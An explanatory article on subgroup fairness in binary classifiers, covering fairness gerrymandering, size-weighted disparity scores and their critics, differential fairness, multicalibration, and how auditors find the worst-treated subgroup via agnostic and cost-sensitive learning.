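# Subgroup fairness in classification: penalising the worst disparity during training

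## Why a classifier can treat each protected group equally and still be unfair

Subgroup fairness requires automated decision rules to treat people alike across many overlapping subgroups, such as black women over 60, as well as across broad groups such as women or black people. This stricter standard exists because a rule can pass every fairness test on the broad groups and still treat some of their intersections very badly. One way to pursue it is to add a penalty during training, when a computer learns the rule from past cases, and to base that penalty on the largest disparity in any subgroup.

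The classifiers discussed here are binary, meaning that each takes a description of a person (income, past debts, exam results) and returns one of two answers, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it". Many first compute a score and return "grant the loan" if it passes a threshold. Each past case in the training data has a label that records what happened, such as whether the borrower repaid. Computer scientists call one of the two answers "positive", such as granting the loan, and say that the classifier "accepts" anyone who receives it. They use these terms even when the positive answer counts against the person, as it does in crime prediction.

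A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, for which unequal treatment is a concern. A marginal group is everyone who shares one value of one protected attribute, such as all women. A subgroup is any set of people defined by a rule over one or more protected attributes. Deleting these attributes from the data does not solve the problem, because other features often allow a good guess at the missing attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects this approach, which it calls "fairness through unawareness", for that reason.

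### Two rates to compare

To say that a classifier treats two groups differently, one has to choose something to measure. Two rates do most of the work in this field:

- acceptance rate of a group = the share of its members whom the classifier accepts
- false positive rate of a group = the share accepted among those members whose true label is negative

Equal acceptance rates across groups are called statistical parity, or demographic parity. The false positive rate matters most when a positive classification causes harm. If the classifier flags people as likely to reoffend, a group's false positive rate is the chance that a member who would not reoffend is flagged.

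The choice between the rates is a real one. Hardt and colleagues object that statistical parity lets a lender accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, so long as the percentages match. It also forbids a perfect predictor whenever the groups really do repay at different rates. Equal false positive rates leave the perfect predictor alone, since it has no false positives anywhere. (A trap for readers of the literature: Hardt and colleagues use "equal opportunity" for equal true positive rates, the share accepted among people whose true label is positive, while some later papers use the same phrase for equal false positive rates.)

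### The gerrymandering example

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with two binary attributes, race (black or white) and sex (male or female). The attributes are independent and evenly split, so each of the four combinations holds a quarter of the people. The classifier accepts black men and white women, and nobody else. Its acceptance rates are:

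| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts 50% of men, women, black people and white people alike. Yet within each combination of race and sex in the table, it accepts either everyone or no one. The false positive rates equal these acceptance rates if the true labels are coin flips independent of race and sex, because the people with negative labels then have the same mix of race and sex as everyone else.

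A marginal rate is an average, so a high rate in one subgroup can mask a low rate in another. The acceptance rate for women, for example, averages the rates for black women and white women. Suppose the four combinations of race and sex are equally large. If acceptance rates are equal for the two sexes and for the two races, then black men and white women must share one rate, and black women and white men must share another. But those two rates can differ by any amount. Both could be 50%, or one could be 100% and the other 0%.

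White men do as badly as black women in this table, but the example looks less contrived when one race is a small minority. Suppose one person in ten is black, and keep everything else as before. A classifier can then reject every black woman, accept every black man, and accept about 56% of white women and 44% of white men. Black women fare far worse than anyone else, yet all four marginal groups still have an acceptance rate of exactly 50%. This is possible because the white majority is so large that small shifts in its rates offset the gap between black women and black men.

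The converse does hold. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that equal rates in all the cells guarantee equal rates in every marginal group, because an average of equal numbers is that same number.

### By design or by accident

Kearns and colleagues named the problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix a result. Lerner (2018), in *Combatting 'Fairness Gerrymandering' with Socially Conscious Algorithms*, describes a deliberate case in which a racist country club owner obeys a rule on fair advertising by showing the club's advertisements only to minorities who live far away and could not afford the dues. Before the problem had this name, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, warned of "subset targeting", in which an advertiser reaches a protected group at the required rate but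 picks which of its members to reach.

This kind of unfairness can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a classifier accepts too few black women, and its designer requires equal acceptance rates by race and by sex. Training can meet both requirements by accepting more black men, which raises the rate for black people, and more white women, which raises the rate for women. The classifier would still accept as few black women as before.

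*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this happens on real data, using four datasets on violent crime in US communities, bar exam results, course performance and income. The team trained classifiers to equalise false positive rates across marginal groups only, then searched for badly treated subgroups. On three of the four datasets, these classifiers did much worse on subgroup fairness than classifiers trained to account for subgroups. On the bar exam data, training for marginal fairness was nearly enough to achieve subgroup fairness too. On every dataset except course performance, reducing the marginal disparities also reduced the subgroup ones, though by less. The team measured all of this on the training data, so the size of the gaps for new people remains unknown.

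VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a more recent case from recruitment, a large randomised experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which leading AI models scored job applications. The models favoured women and disadvantaged black men with identical qualifications. Because an average over all black applicants includes the favoured women, it can understate the harm to black men.

American courts faced the same pattern long before machine learning researchers did. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) discusses a suit that five black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court would not let the plaintiffs sue as black women, rather than on behalf of black people or of women. According to the Women's History Network, the court feared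 new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

### How fast the subgroups multiply

The court's worry was arithmetically sound. Each extra binary attribute doubles the number of cells, so d attributes give 2^d cells. Two attributes give 4, ten give 1,024 and eighteen give 262,144. Eighteen is realistic, since Kearns and colleagues protected that many in their data on 1,994 US communities, most of them percentages and average incomes by race. Even if each attribute were reduced to "high" or "low", more than 99% of the cells would contain no community.

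Cells are only the finest subgroups. A rule can also fix some attributes and leave others open, as "black women of any age" does. Each binary attribute then has three options, so eighteen of them give about 387 million possible rules. Attributes with many values increase the count even faster. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which give 2,520 combinations. The paper objects that it is unclear where to stop intersecting attributes, and it finds no sufficient moral justification for stopping at the marginal groups.

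Many of these subgroups contain too few people for reliable estimates of their rates. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), this is why Kearns and colleagues multiply each disparity by the subgroup's size, so that tiny subgroups carry little weight.

### Why fairness for every set of people is impossible

The list of protected groups has to stop somewhere, because protecting every possible set of people cannot work in practice. If a classifier wrongly accepts some people and rightly rejects others, the people it wrongly accepts form a set with a false positive rate of 100%, which is higher than the rate in the whole population. Kearns and colleagues compare demanding fairness for such sets with overfitting, which means fitting a model to the accidents of one sample. To equalise false positive rates across every set, a classifier would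 have to give the same answer to everyone whose true label is negative. A classifier that is never wrong meets this condition, but so does a useless one that accepts everybody or nobody.

The set does not qualify because nobody could have drawn it up beforehand. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a weather forecast. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days in a city an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast is badly off for the two dry days, but it would be odd to call it unfair to them, because they looked like all the others when the forecaster made the prediction.

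So the collection of subgroups has to be rich but limited. Kearns and colleagues require fairness for every subgroup that some rule from a fixed, fairly simple family can pick out using the protected attributes alone (the next section gives the formal definition). Black women over 60 are one such subgroup. The people whom the classifier got wrong count as a subgroup only if some simple rule over race, sex and age happens to describe them, in which case they have a legitimate complaint.

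### Between groups and individuals

This places subgroup fairness between two older ideas. Group fairness compares rates across a few large, fixed groups. It is easy to check but guarantees an individual almost nothing, because it constrains only averages. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, gives a much stronger guarantee by requiring the classifier to treat similar people similarly. They assume a measure of distance between any two people, from 0 to 1, and let the classifier decide partly at random. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of acceptance may differ by at most 0.1. But someone has to judge how similar any two applicants are for the purpose of lending, and Dwork and colleagues count access to such a measure among the most challenging parts of their proposal.

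Like group fairness, subgroup fairness uses rates that can be checked and needs no measure of similarity between people, but it protects much more narrowly defined groups. It doesn't guarantee fair treatment for any one person. Binns (2020) doubts that group fairness and individual fairness conflict in principle, and attributes the apparent conflict to crude use of the measures. The case for subgroup fairness holds even if Binns is right, because it rests on how much averages over large groups can hide.

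Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently made a similar proposal at about the same time, called multicalibration, which concerns predicted probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% do repay, and likewise for every other predicted probability. Multicalibration requires this within every sufficiently large subgroup in a chosen collection, and the subgroup definitions may use any feature, protected or not.

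The two proposals can conflict. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so an accurate genetic test may well produce more false positives among them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think it would be wrong to scale down those predictions to equalise false positive rates. They also prove that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, which is not true in general of requiring equal acceptance rates or equal false positive rates. Their argument is strongest where the labels are trustworthy. They concede that where the labels reflect past discrimination, there may be good reason for predictions to depart from them deliberately.

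### Gradient descent and penalties

Most modern classifiers learn by gradient descent. A classifier contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how bad its predictions are on the training data as a single number. For each parameter, the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. If the loss measures only prediction error, gradient descent reduces that error regardless of how unfair the classifier becomes as a result.

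A penalty changes what counts as a low loss. The designer adds a second term, so that the computer minimises

prediction loss + λ × penalty

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the penalty counts against prediction error. Everything then depends on what the penalty measures. Take the classifier that accepts only black men and white women, and let the penalty be the largest gap between any group's acceptance rate and the overall rate of 50%. Over the four marginal groups the largest gap is 0, and the penalty does nothing. Over the four cells it is 0.5, and any change that brings the cells closer together now lowers the total, provided that it does not cost too much accuracy. The prediction loss has to stay in the sum, because a classifier that accepts everybody, or nobody, has no disparity in any subgroup whatever.

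## How subgroups are defined and a disparity is scored

Penalising the worst disparity during training requires deciding which subgroups count and how to score the disparity for each one. Both choices affect which subgroup ranks worst. The scoring method has caused more argument, because the best-known formula multiplies each disparity by the size of the subgroup, so a small subgroup can fare very badly and still receive a low score.

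### Cells, conjunctions, linear rules and unions

The subgroup class G is the collection of subgroups for which a designer demands fairness. Kearns and colleagues represent each subgroup by a function g that takes only a person's protected attributes and returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The classifier may also use other information, such as income.

The simplest class of subgroups consists of cells. A cell fixes a value for every protected attribute, so if race, sex and age band are protected, "black women over 60" is a cell and "black women" is not. Everyone belongs to exactly one cell.

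A conjunction fixes some attributes and can leave others open, so the class of conjunctions contains all the cells, all the marginal groups and every group in between, such as "black women" and "women over 60". According to a 2017 ProPublica investigation that Kearns and colleagues cite, Facebook's hate speech policy once defined protected groups this way, using any combination of attributes such as race, sex, religion and national origin.

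Linear threshold rules are more flexible than conjunctions. Each rule gives every protected attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values and counts a person as a member if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose being black, being female and being over 60 each add one point. The rule "at least three points" picks out black women over 60, and any other conjunction can also be written as a linear rule. The rule "at least two points" picks out people with at least two of the three attributes, a group that no single conjunction can describe. Linear rules also handle numerical attributes, such as those in the US communities data, without cutting them into bands.

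However, a linear rule can be hard to interpret. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prefer conjunctions because each one describes a single group that somebody could design help for, while a linear rule may lump together parts of several subgroups. They add that conjunctions are a smaller class and so restrict the classifier less, which should allow better predictions.

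The gerrymandered classifier favoured "black men and white women", a union of cells that even linear rules cannot pick out. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, let the designer choose which unions to protect. They recommend including every cell above a minimum size, every marginal group and every group defined by two attributes. People in cells below that size are then protected only as members of the larger groups.

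Adding subgroups to a class can raise the largest disparity but never lower it. A limit that holds for all conjunctions therefore also holds for all cells.

### The size-weighted disparity

Kearns and colleagues score a subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. A classifier satisfies their definition for acceptance rates if every subgroup g in G meets the condition

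P(g) × |P(accept) − P(accept given g)| ≤ γ

where P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population and γ (gamma) is a tolerance that the designer sets. For false positive rates (FPR) the condition is

P(g and negative label) × |FPR − FPR within g| ≤ γ

Here the size weight is the share of the whole population that both belongs to the subgroup and has a negative label.

In the earlier four-cell example, the classifier accepts only black men and white women. Black women score 0.25 × |0.5 − 0| = 0.125. The other three cells have the same score, while each marginal group scores 0.5 × 0 = 0. The classifier therefore passes with a tolerance of zero if G contains only marginal groups, but passes only with a tolerance of at least 0.125 if G contains the cells. If G also contains the union of black men and white women, the largest score rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

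No subgroup can score above 0.25 under any classifier, because the score equals |P(g and accept) − P(g) × P(accept)|, the absolute value of the covariance between two yes-or-no variables. The formal definition allows any tolerance γ from 0 to 1, but every classifier satisfies it once γ reaches 0.25.

The scale for false positives is smaller still because, as Němeček and colleagues show, the false positive score is the acceptance score among people with negative labels, multiplied by their share of the population. If the labels in the example are coin flips, black women with negative labels make up an eighth of the population, and their score is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625. If only one person in ten has a negative label, no subgroup can score above 0.025. A designer who reuses a tolerance for acceptance scores on false positive scores may therefore end up with a constraint that has no effect.

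The score has a simple meaning in terms of numbers of people. Imagine 100,000 applicants and two subgroups:

- One holds 2% of the applicants and has an acceptance rate 30 percentage points below the overall rate. Its score is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, and its 2,000 members receive 600 fewer acceptances than they would at the overall rate.
- The other holds 40% of the applicants and has an acceptance rate 2 points below the overall rate. Its score is 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008, and its 40,000 members receive 800 fewer acceptances.

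By this measure the larger subgroup is treated worse, because it misses out on more acceptances in total. But the reduction in the chance of acceptance is fifteen times as large for a member of the smaller subgroup. A penalty on the largest score would push training to help the larger subgroup.

### The dispute over the size weight

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that weighting by group size plays down minorities, who are often most exposed to discrimination. In their example, a classifier accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The minority scores 0.175 if it is half the population but about 0.007 if it is 1%, although its members face the same odds. On census data they found that scores tended to rise with group size, so a small group would rarely set the maximum. They do not reject the size-weighted definition outright,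 and they compare it to a utilitarian view on which a gain for many people can outweigh a loss for a few.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that weighting disparities by group size violates "minimal justice", the principle that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. If one group is a tenth the size of another, the definition tolerates a disparity ten times as large. A group whose share of the population is below the tolerance γ has no protection, because a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1. With γ = 0.01, every group under 1% of the population is unprotected.

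The gap in protection is wider when acceptance is rare. If a lender accepts 10% of all applicants, rejecting an entire subgroup puts that subgroup's acceptance rate only 0.1 below the overall rate. With γ = 0.01, the lender could then reject every member of a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population and still pass.

Himmelreich and colleagues also point out that weighting a disparity by group size can discourage developers from collecting more data on a small group. Suppose a model classifies 15% of a group correctly and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, and both accuracy figures stay the same, the score rises to 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). With a tolerance of 0.01, the model passes before the data collection and fails after it. This matters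 because disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so a group that makes up little of the dataset may be a large part of the population.

Without the weight, the subgroup with the noisiest estimate can easily look like the worst. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) gives an extreme example in which an algorithm divides people evenly between two clusters. A subgroup with one member must fall entirely into one cluster, so its gap is as large as possible however good the clustering is. The weight multiplies this gap by 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset.

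A rate estimated from k people has a typical error of at most about 0.5/√k. Multiplying by the subgroup's share, k/n, gives 0.5√k/n, which never exceeds 0.5/√n. So even the smallest subgroup's weighted score is about as reliable as a large one's. Kearns and colleagues prove the stronger result that, given enough data relative to the richness of G and of the family of classifiers, the scores in a sample are close to the true scores for all subgroups and classifiers at once.

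This argument supports caution about groups too small to measure, but the weight also applies to groups that are easy to measure. In a dataset of a million people, a 2% subgroup has 20,000 members, enough to estimate its acceptance rate to within about one percentage point. A 30-point gap is certainly real in that case, but it still scores only 0.006. For large datasets, the argument therefore doesn't justify the full weight. Anyone who keeps it needs another reason, such as the view that what matters is the total number of people harmed.

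### Weaker weights and other comparisons

The table shows five ways to score the two subgroups from the earlier example. The scores use an assumed overall acceptance rate of 50%, which makes the small subgroup's rate 20% and the large one's 48%.

| Measure | Formula for one subgroup | 2% subgroup, 30-point gap | 40% subgroup, 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted disparity | share × gap from overall rate | 0.006 | 0.008 |
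| Unweighted disparity | gap from overall rate | 0.300 | 0.020 |
| Comparison with the rest | gap from rate among non-members | 0.306 | 0.033 |
| Subgroup discrepancy | difference between share of accepted and share of rejected people | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Square-root weight | √share × gap from overall rate | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The most direct answer to the critics is to use an unweighted maximum, which penalises the largest raw gap. Foulds and colleagues mention this option but note that it loses the statistical guarantee the weight provided.

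**Comparison with the rest of the population.** The overall rate includes the subgroup's own members, so measuring the subgroup against it makes the gap look smaller. Comparing members with non-members avoids this. The resulting gap equals the gap from the overall rate divided by (1 − the subgroup's share of the population), so it is almost unchanged for a tiny subgroup and twice as large for a subgroup that is half the population. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses this comparison. Kim and colleagues also use it, comparing both the share of people above a threshold and the whole distribution of a model's scores.

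**Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy.** Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, start from two populations and look for the subgroup whose share differs most between them:

MSD = largest value, over all subgroups g, of |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

The two populations can be a training dataset and a census, to check the data before training a classifier. To check the classifier itself, they are the people it accepts and the people it rejects. In the four-cell example, black women make up none of the accepted people and half of the rejected people, so their discrepancy is 0.5.

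This looks like a different idea from the size-weighted disparity, but Němeček and colleagues prove that the two always pick the same worst subgroup. For any subgroup,

discrepancy = size-weighted disparity / (P(accept) × P(reject))

In the example this gives 0.125 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, as before. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so it changes their scores but not their ranking. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy therefore gives small minorities as little weight as the size-weighted score does. But if a classifier accepts 10% of people, the discrepancy is about eleven times the size-weighted disparity, so a tolerance chosen for one measure is unsuitable for the other.

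The discrepancy over conjunctions lies between two older measures. If the subgroups are only the individual cells, the formula gives the largest difference in any cell. If they include every union of cells, it gives the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the four-cell example that distance is 1, the maximum, because black men and white women together make up all of the accepted people and none of the rejected ones. Němeček and colleagues show that the data needed to estimate the discrepancy over conjunctions grows only in proportion to the number of protected attributes, while for total variation it can grow exponentially.

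**An adjustable size weight.** Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, allow any strength of weight between none and full. They compare average prediction losses instead of acceptance rates:

largest value, over all groups g, of P(g)^k × |average loss in g − average loss overall|

With k = 0 the group's size makes no difference, and with k = 1 the weight is the group's full share. The same exponent can be applied to acceptance rates, as in the last row of the table, where k = ½. Of the two subgroups there, the large one scores higher only if k is above about 0.9, so a weight only slightly weaker than the usual one would direct the penalty to the small subgroup.

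The exponent also determines how tightly a low maximum limits each group's own discrepancy, which can be no larger than the maximum divided by the group's weight. Suppose the maximum is 0.01 and a group holds 1% of the population. With k = 1, the group's average loss could differ from the overall average by as much as 1, which is no limit for a loss between 0 and 1. With k = ½ the limit is 0.1, and with k = 0 it is 0.01.

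Stronger protection for small groups takes more data. Khani and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate the maximum with k = 0 if G contains every possible set of people. For larger k they give a method whose data requirement grows as 1/(error)^(2 + 2/k), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data with k = 1 and 64 times as much with k = ½. In their experiments on four datasets, the gap between training and test values was larger for smaller k. The impossibility result does not apply to an unweighted maximum over a short list of sizeable subgroups.

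Some recent work replaces fixed weights with a test of whether a disparity is larger than chance would produce. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) argues that a size-weighted score still needs a preset threshold for deciding which disparities are unfair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* computes a confidence interval for each subgroup's disparity and bases the score on that interval.

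### Ratios and differential fairness

A gap of one percentage point is small between acceptance rates of 50% and 51% but large between 1% and 2%, and ratios capture this difference. Under the "80% rule" in US guidelines on employment discrimination, it counts as evidence of adverse impact if a disadvantaged group's success rate in a selection process is less than 0.8 times that of an advantaged group. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) extends the idea to subgroups by dividing the lowest rate in any subgroup by the highest. A result of 1 means equal treatment, and the four-cell example gives 0.

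Differential fairness, which Foulds and colleagues introduced, applies the same comparison to every possible outcome, including rejection. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of cells s and t,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y given s) / P(y given t) ≤ e^ε

An ε of 0 means identical rates, and the 80% rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. Cell size does not affect ε. In the example with acceptance rates of 80% and 10%, the largest ratio is 8 and ε is about 2.1, whether the minority is half the population or 1% of it.

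Including rejections can greatly change the score. In a university admissions example from Foulds and colleagues, with two races and two genders, the admission rates of the four subgroups range from 69% to 93%. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.74, slightly below the 0.8 that the 80% rule requires. But the corresponding rejection rates are 31% and 7%, so applicants in one subgroup are about 4.5 times as likely to be rejected as those in another. This ratio determines ε, which is 1.51.

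Ratios can also fail for small groups, because a single cell with no acceptances makes ε infinite, and a cell with only a few members can have none by chance. Foulds and colleagues therefore add a small constant to each count. But when there are many protected attributes and most cells are nearly empty, the constant determines the result, which Němeček and colleagues cite as a reason to avoid the measure. Dropping the size weight protects small groups in principle, but their rates are still hard to estimate from so few members.

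### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires accurate predictions on each subgroup instead of equal treatment across subgroups, but it involves the same decisions about subgroups and size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a predictor α-calibrated on a subgroup if at most a fraction α of its members can be set aside so that, for every predicted probability v, the remaining members who receive v have an average true probability within α of v. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every subgroup in the class.

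Suppose half the members of a group are certain to repay a loan and half are certain not to. A predictor that gives them all a 50% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated on the group as a whole, but it fails multicalibration if the class contains a rule that picks out the half who will repay.

This definition applies the same tolerance α to every subgroup above the minimum size. A subgroup just above the minimum gets full protection and one just below it gets none, whereas a size weight reduces protection gradually as subgroups get smaller.

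Later definitions vary, and some of them bring the size weight back. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a multicalibration method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Their definition takes the people in a group whose predictions fall in a given range, and limits

|average over everyone of (outcome − prediction), counting all other people as zero| ≤ α × τ

where τ is a scale that may depend on the group. Because everyone else counts as zero, the left side is a share of the population multiplied by an average error. If τ is 1 for all groups, a common choice, small groups count for less in the usual way. Tax and colleagues instead let τ grow roughly with the square root of the group's share. Dividing both sides by τ leaves a square-root weight on the left, as with k = ½ above, and the result measures how strong the statistical evidence of an error is.

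*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports both a figure that keeps the size weight and one that divides each group's error by the group's relative size, so that large errors in small groups are visible.

### How small tolerated gaps add up

Weighting by size can also hide unfairness to a large group if the class contains only cells. Suppose half the population are women, and the other protected attributes divide the women into 500 equal cells, each holding 0.1% of the population. The classifier accepts 50% of people overall but only 30% of the women in every cell. Each cell scores 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, which would fall below almost any tolerance. Women as a whole score 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, 500 times as much.

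The cells' scores add up to the score for women because each score measures a shortfall in acceptances as a fraction of the whole population. Gaps in opposite directions would cancel out, but here they are all in the same direction. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves that, for a broad family of measures, exact fairness in every cell implies exact fairness for marginal groups. This guarantee fails once the designer allows a tolerance and multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population.

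Without the size weight, checking the cells is enough for gaps from the overall rate. If every cell is within 20 points of that rate, so is every union of cells, because a union's rate is an average of its cells' rates. Differential fairness has a similar property. Foulds and colleagues prove that any ε that holds for the cells also holds for groups defined by fewer of the attributes. In the admissions example, ε is 1.51 for the cells, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone. With ten binary attributes, a designer who uses differential fairness can therefore check the 1,024 cells and ignore the 58,024 broader groups. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the result to true and false positive rates.

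A designer who keeps the size weight has to include the broader groups in G explicitly. The class of conjunctions already contains them, so it would include the score of 0.1 for women, which a class of cells would miss. Kim and colleagues give an example with four equal cells, two with an acceptance rate of 90% and two with a rate of 10%. Each cell scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which they contrast with an unweighted marginal disparity of 0.4. With the size weight, the marginal group scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twice the score of a cell. The effect is modest here because each marginal group has only two cells, and it grows with the number of cells.

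The same team tested the effect of leaving the marginal groups out of G during training. Across four datasets, they found that this could make the classifier less fair to these groups even when it treated the cells fairly. On census income data, adding the groups defined by pairs of attributes to G improved fairness for those groups without making it worse for the cells or the marginal groups.

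## How the worst-treated subgroup is found

Penalising the worst disparity requires an auditor, a procedure that searches a class of subgroups for the one with the largest disparity. The auditor may run thousands of times during training, so it has to be fast as well as accurate.

### Checking every subgroup

The simplest auditor enumerates the subgroups, computing a rate for each, scoring the gap and keeping the largest. The work grows in proportion to the number of subgroups, so this is practical for a short list. Němeček and colleagues (2026) use a US Census dataset on income whose four protected attributes give 1,229 conjunctions, which a computer can check in seconds. Their dataset on public health insurance covers 138,554 people and has twelve protected attributes, which give about 56 million conjunctions. Testing every person against every conjunction would take nearly 8 trillion steps.

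A better program skips the empty subgroups by going through the people one at a time and updating only the subgroups each person belongs to. Each person belongs to 2^d conjunctions of d attributes, because each attribute is either fixed at that person's value or left open. With twelve attributes, this takes 4,096 updates per person, or about 570 million in all, which is manageable. With thirty attributes, it takes more than a billion per person.

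Linear threshold rules can define even more subgroups. There are infinitely many such rules, although many pick out the same people. In the data on 1,994 US communities, linear rules over the 18 protected attributes can pick out up to about 10^44 different subgroups.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data, because the number of people needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues lacked a way to find the largest gap without checking every subgroup.

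### Turning the search into a prediction problem

Their solution was to treat auditing as a learning task. If a classifier's decisions have nothing to do with race, sex or age, then nobody can guess the decisions from those attributes. If a simple rule does guess them well, the people it picks out are a subgroup that the classifier favours or disfavours. For acceptance rates the procedure is as follows:

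1. Keep only each person's protected attributes and the classifier's decision. The auditor needs no access to the other features, so an outsider could audit a credit-scoring company that keeps its consumer data secret.
2. Treat the decision as the label to predict. The true label plays no part.
3. Search the subgroup class for the rule that best predicts the decision, guessing "accept" for members and "reject" for everyone else. Then search again with the guesses swapped, to catch subgroups that the classifier accepts too rarely.
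4. Compare the winner with the base rate, meaning the accuracy of making the same guess for everybody. A rule that beats it exposes a subgroup with a disparity.

To audit false positive rates, the auditor first drops everyone whose true label is positive and then does the same.

When the classifier accepts exactly half of all people, accuracy and unfairness are two versions of one number. Let p be a subgroup's share of the population and δ the amount by which its acceptance rate exceeds 1/2. Guessing "accept" for members is right for p(1/2 + δ) of the population. Guessing "reject" for the others is right for 1/2 − p(1/2 − δ). These add up to

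accuracy = 1/2 + 2pδ

and pδ is the size-weighted disparity, with a sign that shows its direction.

In the four-cell example, where the classifier accepts only black men and white women, the rule "women" predicts the decision correctly for white women and white men but not for black women and black men. Its accuracy is 50%, so its score is 0. The rule "everyone except black women" is wrong only for white men, which gives 75% accuracy and a score of 0.125. Black women have the same score, because a subgroup and its complement always have the same size-weighted disparity. The union of black men and white women predicts every decision correctly, but an auditor limited to conjunctions or linear rules cannot use it, so the best accuracy it can reach is 75%.

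### The equivalence with weak agnostic learning

Auditing is hard because the connection also holds in the other direction. Whenever some rule in a class predicts the labels with accuracy of at least 1/2 + ε, a weak agnostic learner for that class must return a rule with accuracy of at least 1/2 + ε′, where ε′ may be somewhat smaller than ε. "Agnostic" means that the learner does not assume that some rule fits the labels perfectly, and "weak" means that it only has to beat a coin toss. It must succeed with high probability and in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The formal definition of an auditor is similar, requiring it to return a subgroup that scores at least γ′ whenever some subgroup scores at least γ.

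Suppose half of all decisions are acceptances and we have a weak agnostic learner. If a subgroup scores γ, membership in either the subgroup or its complement predicts the decisions with accuracy 1/2 + 2γ. The learner therefore returns a rule that is nearly as accurate, and solving the same formula for γ gives that rule's score.

Someone with an auditor can also use it on an ordinary prediction problem in which half the labels are positive, by treating the labels as a classifier's decisions. If an accurate rule exists, it defines a badly treated or favoured subgroup. The auditor then returns a subgroup with a similar score, and that subgroup or its complement predicts the labels well. Kearns and colleagues prove that anyone who can audit a subgroup class can learn it, and the reverse, with slightly looser constants that lose up to a factor of two.

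### When acceptances are rare

Plain accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is far from one half. For example, a lender might accept 10% of applicants overall but 40% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the population. The subgroup scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, two-thirds of the highest score possible at that acceptance rate. Predicting "accept" for the subgroup and "reject" for everyone else is 86% accurate, but predicting "reject" for everyone is 90% accurate, so a search for the most accurate rule would miss the subgroup.

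Cost-sensitive classification solves this. Each person carries two costs, one for including them in the subgroup and one for leaving them out, and the task is to find the rule in the class with the lowest total cost. The auditor sets the cost of leaving anyone out to zero, and the cost of including a person to

overall acceptance rate − decision

where the decision is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. With the lender above, including an accepted applicant costs −0.9 and including a rejected one costs 0.1. Divided by the number of people, the total cost of the favoured subgroup is 0.2 × (0.4 × −0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = −0.06, which is its score with the sign reversed. The cheapest rule is therefore the subgroup with the largest disparity, whatever the base rate. Reversing the signs of all the costs and searching again finds the subgroup that the lender accepts too rarely. Each audit thus consists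 of two cost-sensitive problems, and the worse of the two answers wins.

Němeček and colleagues (2025) achieve the same result by weighting each accepted person by 1/(number accepted) and each rejected person by 1/(number rejected), so that accepted and rejected people have equal total weight in the prediction error.

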